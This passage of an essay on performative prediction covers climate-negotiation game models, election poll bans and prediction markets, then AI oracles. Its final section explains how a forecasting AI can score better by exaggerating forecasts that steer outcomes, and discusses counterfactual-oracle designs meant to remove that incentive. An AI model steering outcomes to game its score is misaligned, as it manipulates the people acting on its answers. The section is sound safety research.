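| Stag hunt | Emit | 2 | 1 |

In the tragedy, emitting always pays one point more. In the stag hunt, a country that emits while the other cuts gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because even one large emitter could cause a disaster. Its best choice then depends on what it expects. If it thinks the other country will cut with probability p, cutting is worth 3p and emitting is worth

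2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p,

so it should cut if p is more than one-half. Two countries that distrust each other will both emit in either game, and decades of failed talks therefore fit both.

Kopec's worry also makes the most sense in a stag hunt. Suppose two governments each think there is a 0.6 chance that the other will cut emissions, and so both cut. If they then read that climate change is a tragedy of the commons and lower their estimates to 0.4, both emit, and their failure to cooperate seems to confirm what they read.

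Ortmann and Veit list further candidates. Countries negotiate repeatedly, so they can punish cheating later. Renewable energy is now often cheaper than fossil fuel, so cutting emissions may pay for itself. Governments may also be acting irrationally, because a distant threat feels less real than a pandemic. Kopec also points to hidden costs of burning fossil fuels, such as respiratory disease. Such costs can make a large difference. If each goat in his pasture example cost 50 pence to keep, the farmers would stop at about 15 goats in total instead of 100.

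When several models are consistent with the evidence, Ortmann and Veit want scientists to emphasise the less pessimistic ones. They compare telling the public that climate change is a tragedy of the commons to loading a revolver for Russian roulette. By their reasoning, scientists do better to avoid the tragedy model whether or not it is right, because avoiding it prevents a needless catastrophe if the model is wrong and may at least delay the catastrophe if it is right.

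The calculation omits a benefit of the tragedy model, which is that it shows why a treaty might need penalties. In a stag hunt, countries mainly need reassurance, such as reliable reports that the others are cutting. In a tragedy, a reassured country still does better by emitting, so a treaty needs penalties. A 2-point penalty for emitting would lower the payoffs for emitting from 4 and 1 to 2 and −1, making cutting the better choice whatever the other country did. Diplomats who had heard only about the stag hunt might never propose such a penalty.

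Evidence may also come to favor one model over the other. Countries in a stag hunt can be expected to cut emissions once they are confident that others will, while countries in a tragedy of the commons cannot. Researchers can look for this difference in how governments respond to one another.

Ortmann and Veit reply to the charge of wishful thinking that scientists must choose on practical grounds when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. They add that a self-fulfilling tragedy model is already defective because it leaves out its own influence. That is a good reason to include that influence, but the improved model might still be gloomy. Their case for using many models is more persuasive than their case for stressing the hopeful ones, and it supports presenting the tragedy and the stag hunt side by side.

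### When accuracy leads to the worst outcome

How accurate a forecast is after publication doesn't help us choose between hopeful and gloomy forecasts of cooperation. Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* with a collective risk dilemma, one of the models Kopec recommends as alternatives to the tragedy model. Each member of a group decides whether to pay towards preventing a shared disaster, and if too few pay, everyone risks losing everything.

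Suppose ten people have £10 each, and unless at least five of them pay £2 each, all ten face an 80 percent chance of losing their money. Paying is worthwhile for any one person only if exactly four others pay, because then the £2 removes an expected loss of £8. The £2 is wasted if fewer than four others pay, and the group doesn't need it if more than four do.

A forecaster now announces who will pay, and everyone believes the forecast. If it names five people, each of them sees that the group needs her payment and pays, while the other five keep their money. The forecast is accurate, and the group ends up with £90. If the forecast names seven people, everyone decides that enough others will pay, so nobody pays. The forecaster learns from this and next predicts that nobody will pay. No single person can then prevent the disaster, so nobody pays. This forecast is also accurate and stays accurate,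 but the group can expect to keep only £20.

If the first forecast names more or fewer than five people, eventually nobody pays. For example, if it names four, the other six each believe they are the missing fifth and pay. The next forecast names those six, and nobody pays. If the forecaster starts by tossing a coin for each of the ten people, the chance of naming exactly five is 252 in 1,024, or about 25 percent. In a group of 100 that needs 50 payers, the chance of naming exactly 50 is 8 percent. Góis and colleagues prove a similar general result for groups in which everyone's choice affects everyone else: a forecaster who keeps retraining for accuracy will probably drive cooperation to its minimum.

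In this group, an accurate forecast with a good outcome exists, but the forecaster fails to find it. In some other networks, no such forecast exists. Suppose A has two neighbours, B and C, who do not know each other, and each person is safe only if at least two-thirds of the group made up of that person and their neighbours pay. B is then safe only if both A and B pay, and C is safe only if both A and C pay. But if B and C both pay, A is safe without paying and will keep the money. B and C are not safe without A's payment, so they will not pay either, and the only accurate forecast is that nobody pays.

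Góis and colleagues also let people lose trust in a forecaster who makes mistakes, which limits how long a false but helpful forecast can work. They then use a model of how people respond to train a forecaster for welfare as well as accuracy. This forecaster achieves more cooperation but is somewhat less accurate. Real people are less calculating than the model assumes, and groups in laboratory versions of the game sometimes avert the disaster. Still, hopeful forecasts may not help in a shared-risk game. In the model, a forecast that plenty of others will contribute leads people to contribute less, which makes the forecast false.

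### Whether scientists may choose a model for its effects

Suppose a scholar replaces the tragedy with the stag hunt because she hopes to encourage a treaty, but tells her readers only that the new model fits the facts. Ortmann's *Performative Paternalism* builds on Winsberg and Harvard's objections about pandemic models to separate four wrongs she may be committing. She hides from readers that she is trying to change the negotiations, which they think she is describing. She takes over a role that belongs to politicians. If she leaves out signs that countries are free-riding, she misdescribes the negotiations. She also imposes an outcome on people who might reject it, such as coal miners.

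Ortmann calls this paternalism, which he defines as making decisions for other people without their consent, supposedly for their own good. He nevertheless thinks that it can be justified when a model is already doing harm. His argument has four premises, all of which assume that a performative effect already exists:

1. The scientist can keep using the model, publish nothing, or replace the model with another.
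2. Each of these options affects how well the original model fits the world.
3. Each is paternalistic, because the scientist cannot get everyone's consent and the choice bears on their well-being.
4. She has to take one of the options, so at least one must be justified.

He concludes that performative paternalism is justified in such cases.

She could do any of these things openly, but Ortmann gives two reasons for not treating disclosure as a fourth option. A summary for policy-makers has no room for a detailed account of its own likely effects, and disclosure that offers a different explanation of events amounts to replacing the model.

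Neither reason is convincing. The IPCC had room for a confidence level on its claim about the tragedy of the commons, so it could have added a sentence saying that other models fit the same record and that governments' expectations may affect which one comes true. The second reason is unconvincing because replacing a model openly differs morally from replacing it secretly, even though both may belong in the same category. Openness removes the first of Ortmann's four wrongs and much of the third, since readers who know what the author wants can allow for it.

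Disclosure also helps to test the model, because a need for secrecy is a fair sign that something is wrong. The scholar can say that she hopes for a treaty and still truthfully state that in a stag hunt each country does best to cut emissions if it expects the others to. Her readers have as much reason to believe this as before. An exaggerated model would no longer persuade them once its author admitted the exaggeration.

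Disclosing a climate model's effects is not the same as getting consent from the people it affects, and Ortmann is right that nobody could ask them all. Disclosure can also have effects of its own, as it did for the borrowers who learned their scores. If a government learns that pessimistic models have influenced its rivals, it has one more reason to expect those rivals to emit.

The step from "she must choose" to "some choice is justified" assumes that nobody ever faces a choice in which every option is wrong. Most people would accept this, although some moral philosophers do not. Even if most people are right, the argument shows only that one of the three options is justified, and that option could be keeping the tragedy model. Ortmann accepts that the answer depends on the case. His reasons for dropping the tragedy model come from the damage he thinks it does, which the four premises do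 not settle.

The third premise also rests on too broad a meaning of "paternalistic". A scholar who keeps the tragedy model because she thinks it is true is not trying to do anyone good against their will. If she counts as paternalistic just because her choice has consequences, then so does almost everyone who publishes on a public question, and the claim that paternalism can be justified becomes much less surprising. Finally, the argument depends on the model actually discouraging cooperation. Ortmann finds Kopec's case for this convincing, but Kopec described it as incomplete.

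### Steering under a mandate

Some people openly use models to change outcomes because that is their job. Economists who design auctions are the clearest example. Van Basshuysen explains that they choose rules that will make people behave as the model assumes, rather than simply predicting behavior under existing rules. They then persuade a government to adopt the new rules.

A sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid is a simple example. If a licence is worth £100 million to a company, the company can do no better than bid £100 million. A higher bid changes the result only if a rival has bid more than £100 million, and the company would then pay more than the licence is worth. A lower bid wouldn't reduce the price if the company won, and it might lose the company a profitable licence. The model's prediction that companies will bid what the licence is worth to them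 should therefore come true once the government adopts the rule, and the government doesn't need to know their valuations beforehand.

Van Basshuysen argues that such a model should be judged by whether it achieves its purpose, and that a correct prediction does not prove that it has. If the government pays people to get vaccinated and uptake reaches the target, as many people might have got vaccinated without the payments. Success in one place also does not guarantee success in another. After Britain's auction of 3G mobile licences succeeded, other European countries copied the design without considering local conditions enough, and their auctions failed.

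Ortmann finds none of his four wrongs in ordinary auction design. The economists act openly at a government's request, bidders know that people invented the rules and could change them, and the government is responsible for the goal. He concedes that economists may sometimes influence the choice of goal in hidden ways. The same approach could work for climate policy if governments asked economists to design a treaty with penalties that make cutting emissions worthwhile. The governments would have to agree to the penalties themselves, since there is no world government to impose them.

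Central banks influence behaviour more directly, by telling people what to expect. If firms and workers believe a forecast of 2 percent inflation, they will set prices and wages to match, which helps bring inflation to 2 percent. Ortmann suggests that central banks may have a licence, or even a duty, to make predictions for this purpose.

His best-known example is Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank during the euro crisis. In the summer of 2012, investors who feared a break-up of the euro were demanding high interest from Spain and Italy, which made the countries' debts harder to repay. Draghi said in July that the bank would do "whatever it takes" within its mandate to preserve the currency, and that it would be enough. Borrowing costs fell. In September the bank announced the terms of a programme for buying government bonds, which it never used. It was clear that Draghi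 meant to calm the markets, and the bank had the money to keep his promise. A game theorist with a hopeful model of climate talks has no such power to make it come true. Even Draghi's mandate was disputed. Opponents in Germany challenged the programme in court, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in 2015.

The Bank of England has since moved some way from steering towards exposing. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed its forecasting and recommended publishing alternative scenarios alongside the main forecast. The Bank now does this, and in May 2025 it described one scenario in which weak demand brought inflation down and another in which inflation lasted longer. Such scenarios show readers how the outlook depends on events. But the Bank also sets the interest rate, so investors may read its choice of scenarios as a hint about its plans.

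### Foreseeable harm and concentrated influence

Most scientists have no mandate to steer events, but they may still have to consider the effects of what they publish. Caterina Marchionni and Marion Godman argued in 2022 that scientists have a duty to anticipate harmful effects of their publications and, where possible, prevent them. One of their cases, as van Basshuysen recounts, is research on differences between men's and women's cognitive abilities, which could reinforce stereotypes. Scientists who foresee this should change how they communicate their findings.

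Some philosophers reply that people's reactions to research are too unpredictable for scientists to be responsible for them. Godman and Marchionni think this is exaggerated. A scientist can often foresee the direction of an effect without knowing its size. But in the climate case even the direction is uncertain, because the tragedy model might discourage governments or alarm them into acting. The duty would then require less than Ortmann and Veit want. Game theorists would have to state what the model assumes and find out how negotiators use it, but not stop teaching it.

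Van Basshuysen accepts the duty but worries more about concentrated performative power, by which he means poor work that has great influence. He calls it a monopoly when a single result has this influence and a tyranny of the majority when many similar results do.

His main example is a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which linked public debt above 90 percent of GDP with negative growth. Governments around the world cited it to justify spending cuts, and several other economists published supporting findings. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, then a graduate student, and two co-authors found a spreadsheet error and serious flaws in the method. Van Basshuysen says the case counts as a monopoly only if the paper helped cause the cuts. Governments that wanted to cut spending anyway may have cited it as an excuse.

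He proposes competition as the remedy. Universities could hire economists with more varied approaches, journals could accept a wider range of methods, and governments could consult more disciplines. In the stag hunt, a government that has read only the tragedy model might estimate a 0.4 chance that its rival will cut emissions, and so decide to emit. If a second model raised that estimate to 0.6, the government would cut. Science would then have changed the outcome more than if the government had ignored both models, but few people would object.

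Competition between models helps only if better models tend to win. Van Basshuysen does not want every view to have equal influence, since scientists rightly agree that humans are warming the planet. He admits that nobody can say exactly when influence becomes excessive, and the tragedy of the commons is an especially hard case. The IPCC's endorsement gave the model great influence, but whether it deserved that influence depends on how well it describes governments. The failed negotiations don't settle this, because they fit rival models equally well.

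## Election polls and bans on publishing them

Many countries ban the publication of opinion polls shortly before an election. A poll records how people say they will vote, and it becomes a prediction when readers take it as a guide to the result. If voters react to that prediction, the result may change. A ban reduces this performative effect by withholding the prediction from voters.

### Whether a published forecast can come true

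Morgenstern argued that public economic forecasts must fail, and his argument would apply to election forecasts too. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, he believed the problem affected all forecasts about society, unlike forecasts about nature. He illustrated it with Sherlock Holmes, who is fleeing Moriarty on the train to Dover. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, Holmes should get off at an earlier station. If Moriarty foresees that, Holmes should stay on the train, and so on without end.

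Two proofs published in 1954 showed that a self-consistent forecast exists, meaning one that remains correct after people react to it. Herbert Simon's proof concerned election forecasts, and *The Predictability of Social Events*, by the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, concerned prices. Both proofs assume that the outcome responds continuously to the published figure, so a small change in the figure never makes the outcome jump.

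Suppose a candidate would win 52 percent of the vote without any polls. After a poll that gives her a share p, she wins

v(p) = 0.52 + 0.2(p − 0.5),

because some voters move towards whoever is ahead, which political scientists call a bandwagon effect. If the pollster publishes 52 percent, she wins 52.4 percent. If the pollster publishes 52.5 percent, she wins 52.5 percent, so that forecast is self-consistent. Such a figure exists for any continuous reaction. The result cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 100 percent, so somewhere in between the two must be equal.

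To find that figure, the pollster has to know how voters will react. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes knowing how many people will believe the forecast. If half the voters in the example ignored polls, the effect would shrink from 0.2 to 0.1, and a published figure of 52.5 percent would lead to a result of 52.25. Nobody would notice the difference, since a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. In a race like this one, pollsters have much more trouble measuring opinion than allowing for their own influence. Grunberg and Modigliani drew a similar conclusion about social forecasting in general. Jordan (1980) was less optimistic, finding in *On the predictability of economic events* that in markets with uncertainty a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow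 class of data.

A pollster can also have no correct figure to publish if people's reactions change abruptly. Suppose a party moves its volunteers to another district as soon as a poll gives its candidate 52 percent or more. She wins 53 percent if they stay and 51 percent if they leave, so any published figure below 52 is too low and any figure of 52 or more is too high. If the volunteers decided for themselves and left at different points between 51 and 53, the result would fall gradually and a forecast of 52 would be correct.

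The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon had no right to assume continuity, because votes come in whole numbers. Barrow (1998) made the same objection in *In short*, a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, after the economist Steven Durlauf had dismissed it as missing the point. Aubert and Barrow are right about the theorem, and the problem is real in a very small electorate. For example, if a committee member always votes the opposite way to the chair's public prediction, that prediction will always be wrong.

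In a large electorate, a published forecast can usually be accurate even if it affects the result. Suppose that raising the forecast of a candidate's votes by one never changes the candidate's actual total by more than one. As the forecast rises from zero to the whole electorate, the actual total starts at or above it and ends at or below it, and the gap changes by at most two votes at each step. So at least one forecast must be within one vote of the result it produces, which is accurate enough unless the election is almost tied.

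Aubert also argued that mathematics alone cannot establish what is possible in society, and that the proof was unnecessary because published election forecasts do sometimes come true. These successes refute the claim that every published forecast must fail, but they don't show whether the forecasts changed any votes, and Simon's argument covers forecasts that did. Still, only observation can show whether voters react smoothly or in jumps. The dispute also mattered to philosophers because some of them saw self-defeating predictions as a fundamental difference between social and physical science, according to *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, another attack on Simon's proof.

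### Three accurate polls with three different winners

Sometimes several published figures would be accurate, each with a different result. Suppose candidate A has 40 percent of the vote. The other 60 percent prefer both B and C to A, but are evenly split between them. A fifth of this group always vote for B and a fifth always vote for C, while the rest are willing to switch to whichever of the two seems more likely to beat A. If a poll gives B a share p of the group, B wins a share

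v(p) = 0.5 + 3(p − 0.5),

with a minimum of 0.2 and a maximum of 0.8. This reaction is S-shaped: flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Three forecasts are self-consistent.

| Published share of the group for B | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 12% | 48% | C |
| 50% | 40% | 30% | 30% | A |
| 80% | 40% | 48% | 12% | B |

A pollster who understood this could choose the winner and still publish an accurate figure. Palacio-Vera uses "trackers" for people who do what they expect others to do, such as depositors in a bank run, and "hermits" for people who do the opposite, such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam. He finds that when nearly everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast, a correct public prediction may be possible even if nobody could have made a correct private one.

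An honest pollster can also decide the result by accident. In a random sample of 600 people from this group, B's share will typically be off by about 2 points. If the first poll puts B at 52 percent, B's actual share rises to 56. A second poll that accurately reports 56 percent then raises it to 68, which gives B 40.8 percent of all votes and a narrow lead over A. If the first poll had put B at 48 percent, C would have gained the same advantage. Averaging several polls would reduce the initial error but not stop the drift, since even a first estimate of 51 percent leads to 53, 59 and then 77.

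A false poll works the same way. If C's supporters falsely report B's support as 45 percent, B's share falls to 35, and an accurate poll reporting this reduces it to 20. The later, accurate polls make the false one look right.

Yet without any polls, A would win even though 60 percent of voters preferred both other candidates to A. The polls let this majority unite behind one of the two. Polls probably matter most in contests like this. According to a reply in the comments on *About those claims that the election forecasts hurt the Democrats in November* (2021), polls can affect votes in many ways in a primary with several similar candidates, but much less in a general election between two parties.

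### How much polls affect voters

Polls can push voters in opposite directions. The political scientist Guy Lachapelle, whose evidence the Ontario Court of Justice considered in a case about a Canadian ban, listed five possible effects. People may join the leading side, support the underdog, stay at home because the result seems certain, become more interested in the election, or vote to prove the polls wrong. A Canadian government paper concluded in 1986 that polls influenced few people and that the effects cancelled out, but a royal commission reported in 1991 that polls had measurable effects on voters' choices.

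France provides better evidence of how knowing the likely result affects voters. Before a reform in 2005, people in its western overseas territories, such as Martinique, were still voting when mainland television announced very accurate estimates of the result. They now vote a day before the mainland. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) uses the reform to compare turnout with and without this information. Knowing the exit polls (surveys of people who have just voted) lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points. People who did vote were more likely to choose the expected winner.

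The winner's share could rise without anyone switching sides if the loser's supporters were more likely than the winner's to stay at home. Suppose that in a group of 100 citizens, 35 would vote for each of two candidates. If four of the winner's supporters and seven of the loser's stay at home, turnout falls by 11 points and the winner's share rises from 50 to 52.5 percent.

Polls before election day should have a smaller effect on turnout, because they leave more doubt about the result. In French presidential elections, the presidency is also the only contest on the ballot, so voters who think the race is over have little other reason to vote. In the United States, voters on the west coast may hear who has won the presidency but still have other offices to fill. Studies of these voters have produced mixed results, and the American research that Lachapelle reviewed found either no effect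 or a drop in turnout of 1 to 5 percent. An exit poll may even raise turnout. When more people voted in the last hours of a Danish referendum, some observers credited an exit poll that suggested the proposal would fail.

The form of a forecast matters too. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, start from a standard model in which a person votes if

P × B + D > C,

where P is her perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit if her side wins, D is her sense of duty and C is the cost of voting. A forecast that makes the result look certain lowers P. In this model, it can keep her at home only if her sense of duty does not already outweigh the cost.

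News organisations increasingly report a candidate's probability of winning instead of her expected share of the vote. If her expected share is μ and the forecast's standard error is σ, her probability of winning a two-candidate race is

1 − Φ((0.5 − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A candidate at 52 percent in a poll of about 1,000 people, with a standard error of 1.6 points, has an 89 percent chance of winning. But total error in polls is often about twice as large as sampling error alone, according to research that Westwood and colleagues cite. Doubling the standard error reduces her chance to 73 percent. All three numbers describe the same poll, but 89 percent sounds far more decisive than 52.

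Westwood and colleagues showed forecasts to 4,151 Americans. Those who saw a probability of winning were more certain that the leader would win than those who saw an expected vote share, and about one in ten confused the probability with a vote share. In a separate game that simulated elections, people voted less often as the stated odds moved away from 50:50. Vote-share projections had no detectable effect on how often people voted.

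It is less clear that such forecasts have decided a real election. More than 30 percent of Democrats surveyed in 2016 expected Hillary Clinton to win comfortably, and people who expected a one-sided result have been about 2.5 percent less likely to vote over the years. Even if that expectation caused the lower turnout, and did so only among Clinton's supporters, she would have lost about 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 percent of their votes. With 48 supporters per 100 voters, her margin would have fallen by about 0.4 points. That could decide a state as close as Michigan was in 2016, but hardly any other contest. The forecasts' effect was probably smaller, since ordinary polls also showed Clinton ahead.

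### What the bans cover

In 1977, France banned publishing polls in the week before each round of voting, and in 2002 it shortened the ban to election day and the day before. Italy bans publishing polls for the last 15 days of a campaign, and Spain for the last five. Bans on releasing exit polls while people are still voting are more common. Morton and colleagues cite a 2003 survey of 66 countries, in which 41 of the 59 that allowed exit polls prohibited publishing the results until voting had ended. In Germany, the fine for publishing them early can reach 50,000 euros. The United States has no such ban.

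A ban on publishing exit polls early keeps some voters from learning how others have already voted, and it ends when the last polling station closes. A ban on publishing polls during the campaign withholds information from everyone who has yet to vote, including people who would use it to choose between B and C.

Canada had a ban of this second kind, which ran from midnight on the Friday before a Monday election until voting ended. Breaking it could lead to two years in prison. Two newspaper companies challenged the law. The government replied that polls look scientific but have weaknesses that the public rarely hears about, and that nobody has time to rebut a poll published at the last minute. The Ontario court upheld the ban. It accepted evidence that newspapers in the 1988 election had often printed too little about a poll's methods, such as the wording of its questions, for readers to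 judge it.

### Why Canada's Supreme Court struck down a ban

In *Thomson Newspapers Co. et al. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (1998), five of eight Supreme Court of Canada judges overturned the law. According to the summary in the Court's *Bulletin of Proceedings* (1998), the majority worried about inaccurate polls rather than polls' influence on voters. They accepted the aim of protecting voters from inaccurate polls that appear too late for anyone to check, but they did not think that giving voters a few days' rest from polls was important enough to justify limiting free expression.

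In the majority's view, the law was a crude way to pursue this aim. It suppressed accurate polls along with bad ones. It also did too little about a misleading poll published just before the ban, because pollsters did not have to disclose their methods, so critics had little to examine. Parliament could have required this disclosure without banning anything, and the government had not explained why Parliament hadn't. The majority presumed that voters are rational and would usually discount a single bad poll, and refused to take "the most uninformed and naive voter as the standard". Canada Watch's *Horse race of another kind* (1999) recounts that the majority called the idea of shielding voters from such information "gravely insulting".

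The three dissenting judges thought Parliament had struck a reasonable balance. They reasoned that polls influence voters, that late polls can be wrong, and that critics need time to respond. The ban was short and covered only one kind of information. The dissenters saw no equally effective alternative, and did not think the constitution required Parliament to find the least restrictive measure.

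The majority's confidence in voters is more reasonable when the bandwagon effect is weak. In the two-candidate example, a false poll that gives the candidate 57 percent raises her share from 52 percent to only 53.4, so the next accurate poll reveals the error. Their confidence is less reasonable in the three-candidate race, because the accurate polls move towards the false one. Disclosing sample sizes and question wording would help critics find a badly made poll, but it would not tell voters how other people would react to it, just as publishing the formula for a criminal risk score does not reveal how judges use it.

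But the ban could also have protected the false poll. If a poll came out on the last permitted day, no new poll could contradict it before the election, although critics could still attack its methods. The law applied only to new results, so voters could still react to old ones. In the three-candidate race, suppose a poll puts B at 52 percent among A's opponents and a ban then begins. B's share rises to 56 percent of that group, or 33.6 percent of all votes, and A wins. Another poll, if accurate, would have shown A's opponents that B was pulling ahead, and B would have won.

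Lachapelle made a similar point about strategic voting, in which supporters of a third-place candidate switch to their second choice to keep out the candidate they like least. A ban makes it harder for these voters to choose because they need recent polls. They are also the most vulnerable to false polls. A strategic voter who wrongly believes that her favourite is in third place may help to defeat him, while someone who always votes for her favourite would not change her vote.

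The right to this information therefore deserves particular weight when there are more than two serious candidates, although the risk of manipulation is also greatest then. More polls from independent firms would help voters detect an isolated false poll, if it had not already changed many votes. A ban prevents this check at the end of the campaign.

After the ruling, the Canadian government proposed a shorter ban. A witness in the House of Commons of Canada's *HAFF Committee Meeting* objected that the government still had no evidence of significant harm. Parliament eventually required pollsters to disclose their methods and banned new polls only on election day. These rules are close to what the majority had recommended, although a pollster can still publish a misleading poll the evening before the election.

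### Private polls and prediction markets during a ban

A ban on publication does not stop parties from taking polls. The newspapers in the Canadian case argued that the ban let only a political elite who could pay for polls see the results. Parties can also leak results selectively. In the three-candidate race, B's campaign would have good reason to leak a private poll that put B at 52 percent, while C's campaign would keep a similar finding quiet. Voters would then hear about polls mainly from people who wanted to influence their votes.

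In *R. v. Bryan* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada narrowly upheld a ban on reporting results from places where voting had finished to places where it had not. Justice Bastarache, who had written the majority's reasons in the earlier poll case, argued that the ban protected "informational equality" by preventing some voters from having information that others lacked. By the same reasoning, a ban on published polls looks harder to justify if campaigns and wealthy investors can still consult private ones.

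According to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, the dissenters in *Bryan* thought that modern telecommunications had made the ban obsolete. Parliament later repealed it. France has had similar trouble. In 2007, so many French voters looked for exit polls on Swiss and Belgian newspaper sites that some of the sites crashed. Results also leaked online before voting ended in Germany in 2009 and in France in 2012.

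A ban can reduce a poll's influence even if the result leaks. If only a tenth of voters see the leaked figure and they react to it as other voters would, the effect in the two-candidate example falls from 0.2 to 0.02. A poll of 52.5 percent then raises the candidate's share to 52.05 percent instead of 52.5. But only voters who know where to look or whom to ask can take the poll into account.

Prediction markets make information from polls easier to find. On sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if a candidate wins, so a price of 60 cents suggests roughly a 60 percent chance of winning. In November 2025, Google announced that it would show prices from both companies on its finance pages, and in December CNN agreed to use Kalshi's data in its coverage. Voters who cannot read a new poll because of a ban may therefore still see its effect on a price.

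Market prices can help strategic voters by showing who is most likely to beat A. But they give a probability of winning, which Westwood and colleagues found more misleading and more discouraging to voters than a vote share. A ban that covers polls but not markets may therefore replace a forecast that has little effect on turnout with one that has a larger effect.

Private polls can also affect market prices. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a French trader commissioned his own polls and bet tens of millions of dollars on Donald Trump through Polymarket. Other traders could see the price move but not the evidence behind it. During a ban on published polls, they would have had even less information to check the price against.

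Prediction market prices can also repeat an error in a forecast instead of providing independent evidence against it. On the night of the 2018 US congressional elections, an error in FiveThirtyEight's live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60 percent chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on the prediction market PredictIt also rose above 50 percent.

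Someone could also push up a price to influence voters. If a contract is really worth 50 cents, a backer who buys a million of them at an average of 60 cents can expect to lose $100,000, which is less than many advertising campaigns cost. Better-informed traders would profit by selling until the price fell, but they might act too slowly if no new polls were available to show that the price was wrong.

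Governments could extend the bans to prediction markets, but so far they have mostly relied on gambling law. Romania's gambling regulator blacklisted Polymarket in October 2025, after heavy trading on the country's presidential election earlier that year. It objected that the company had no licence, not that its prices might influence voters. Blocking a site reduces the number of voters who see its prices, but access is unequal because some people can get around the block.

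News organisations could reduce the influence on turnout without withholding anything, by reporting expected vote shares with a realistic margin of error and giving the probability of winning less prominence. In the experiments by Westwood and colleagues, vote shares made people less certain of the result and did not detectably discourage them from voting. Reporting polls this way would not prevent a false poll from uniting voters behind C, but it would leave honest pollsters free to publish a correction.

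## AI forecasters and forecasts about AI

A pollster who can choose between several forecasts that would each prove accurate if published might choose one to help a candidate. An AI system could make similar choices even if it wasn't designed to favor a candidate, because some outcomes are easier to predict than others. This matters for oracle AI, a proposal to make a very capable system safer by allowing it only to answer questions. Such a system could not spend money or operate machines, but people would act on its answers.

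### Why exaggeration can improve a score

Researchers usually grade forecasts with a proper scoring rule, such as squared error. Under such a rule, forecasters expect their best score when they report exactly what they believe, provided the report doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied the case where the report does affect the outcome.

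Suppose an AI system publishes the probability p that a company will miss a debt payment. Lenders react to the forecast, and the company then misses the payment with probability

q(p) = 0.64 + 0.2p.

A forecast of 80 percent is self-consistent and has an expected squared error of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A forecast of 90 percent raises the true probability to 82 percent. It is wrong by 8 points, but its expected squared error is lower:

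0.08² + 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.154.

As with the lender's scores, a more certain outcome reduces the error. Here, however, the forecast with the best score is also inaccurate.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild mathematical conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each. The best-scoring forecasts were an average distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities, about the same as overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by 7.

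Ordinary training does not reward this exaggeration, because it fits the forecasts to past outcomes, which they can no longer change. With repeated retraining, the system in the example would settle at 80 percent, just as the lender's score settled at its self-consistent value. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which a system might still come to exploit its influence:

- It searches through possible answers for the one with the best expected score.
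- Something other than ordinary training selects between models. For example, a company that tests many models on live forecasts and keeps the one with the lowest error would choose a model that says 90 percent over one that says 80.
- It learns from past records to pursue accuracy, and continues to do so where its forecasts affect the outcome.
- Developers build it by a method that does not adjust a model step by step to reduce its error.

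Hudson mentions the extreme worry that "a dead human is more predictable than a live one". A system would need enormous influence for that to matter, but a much weaker system could cause the company in the example to lose its credit.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a design called the counterfactual oracle. After the oracle answers a question, a random draw occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer. In all other cases the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is

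I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the outcome, o is the answer and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle can affect its score only when nobody reads the answer, so it does best to predict what will happen if nobody reads it.

A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to steer outcomes, but its forecasts still influence them. In the example of the road into the city, it would give the private forecast of 0.9, and drivers who read it would still stay away.

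Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the resulting error with 26 invented companies, whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody read the forecast. When people did read it, a company earned 70 percent of that profit plus 60 percent of the forecast. A small neural network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody read its forecasts, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For example, a company that would have earned 6 received a forecast of 6 and then earned 7.8. If the published forecast had been 10.5, the company would have earned 10.5.

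People sometimes want to know what would happen if nobody read the prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want answers that become false because people act on them. A counterfactual oracle could tell a town how likely it is to flood if nobody receives a warning, but not how much a warning would help.

If the oracle hides one answer in 100, the town misses one flood warning in 100. The oracle also learns only from hidden answers, so it needs about 50,000 questions to get 500 training examples. After an answer is hidden, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. An automatic process must also be able to check the answer. An oracle can usefully predict whether a treatment works only if doctors test the treatment even when the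 oracle's answer stays hidden. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version that hides answers only in the imagined world the system uses for planning. The town could then read every warning, but the forecasts would depend on how well the system models that world.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of answers that its users consider safe. This makes it harder for the oracle to manipulate anyone, but people can still act on its answer. An oracle that picks next week's best-performing share from a list could make its prediction come true by prompting investors to buy that share.

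### Better scoring rules

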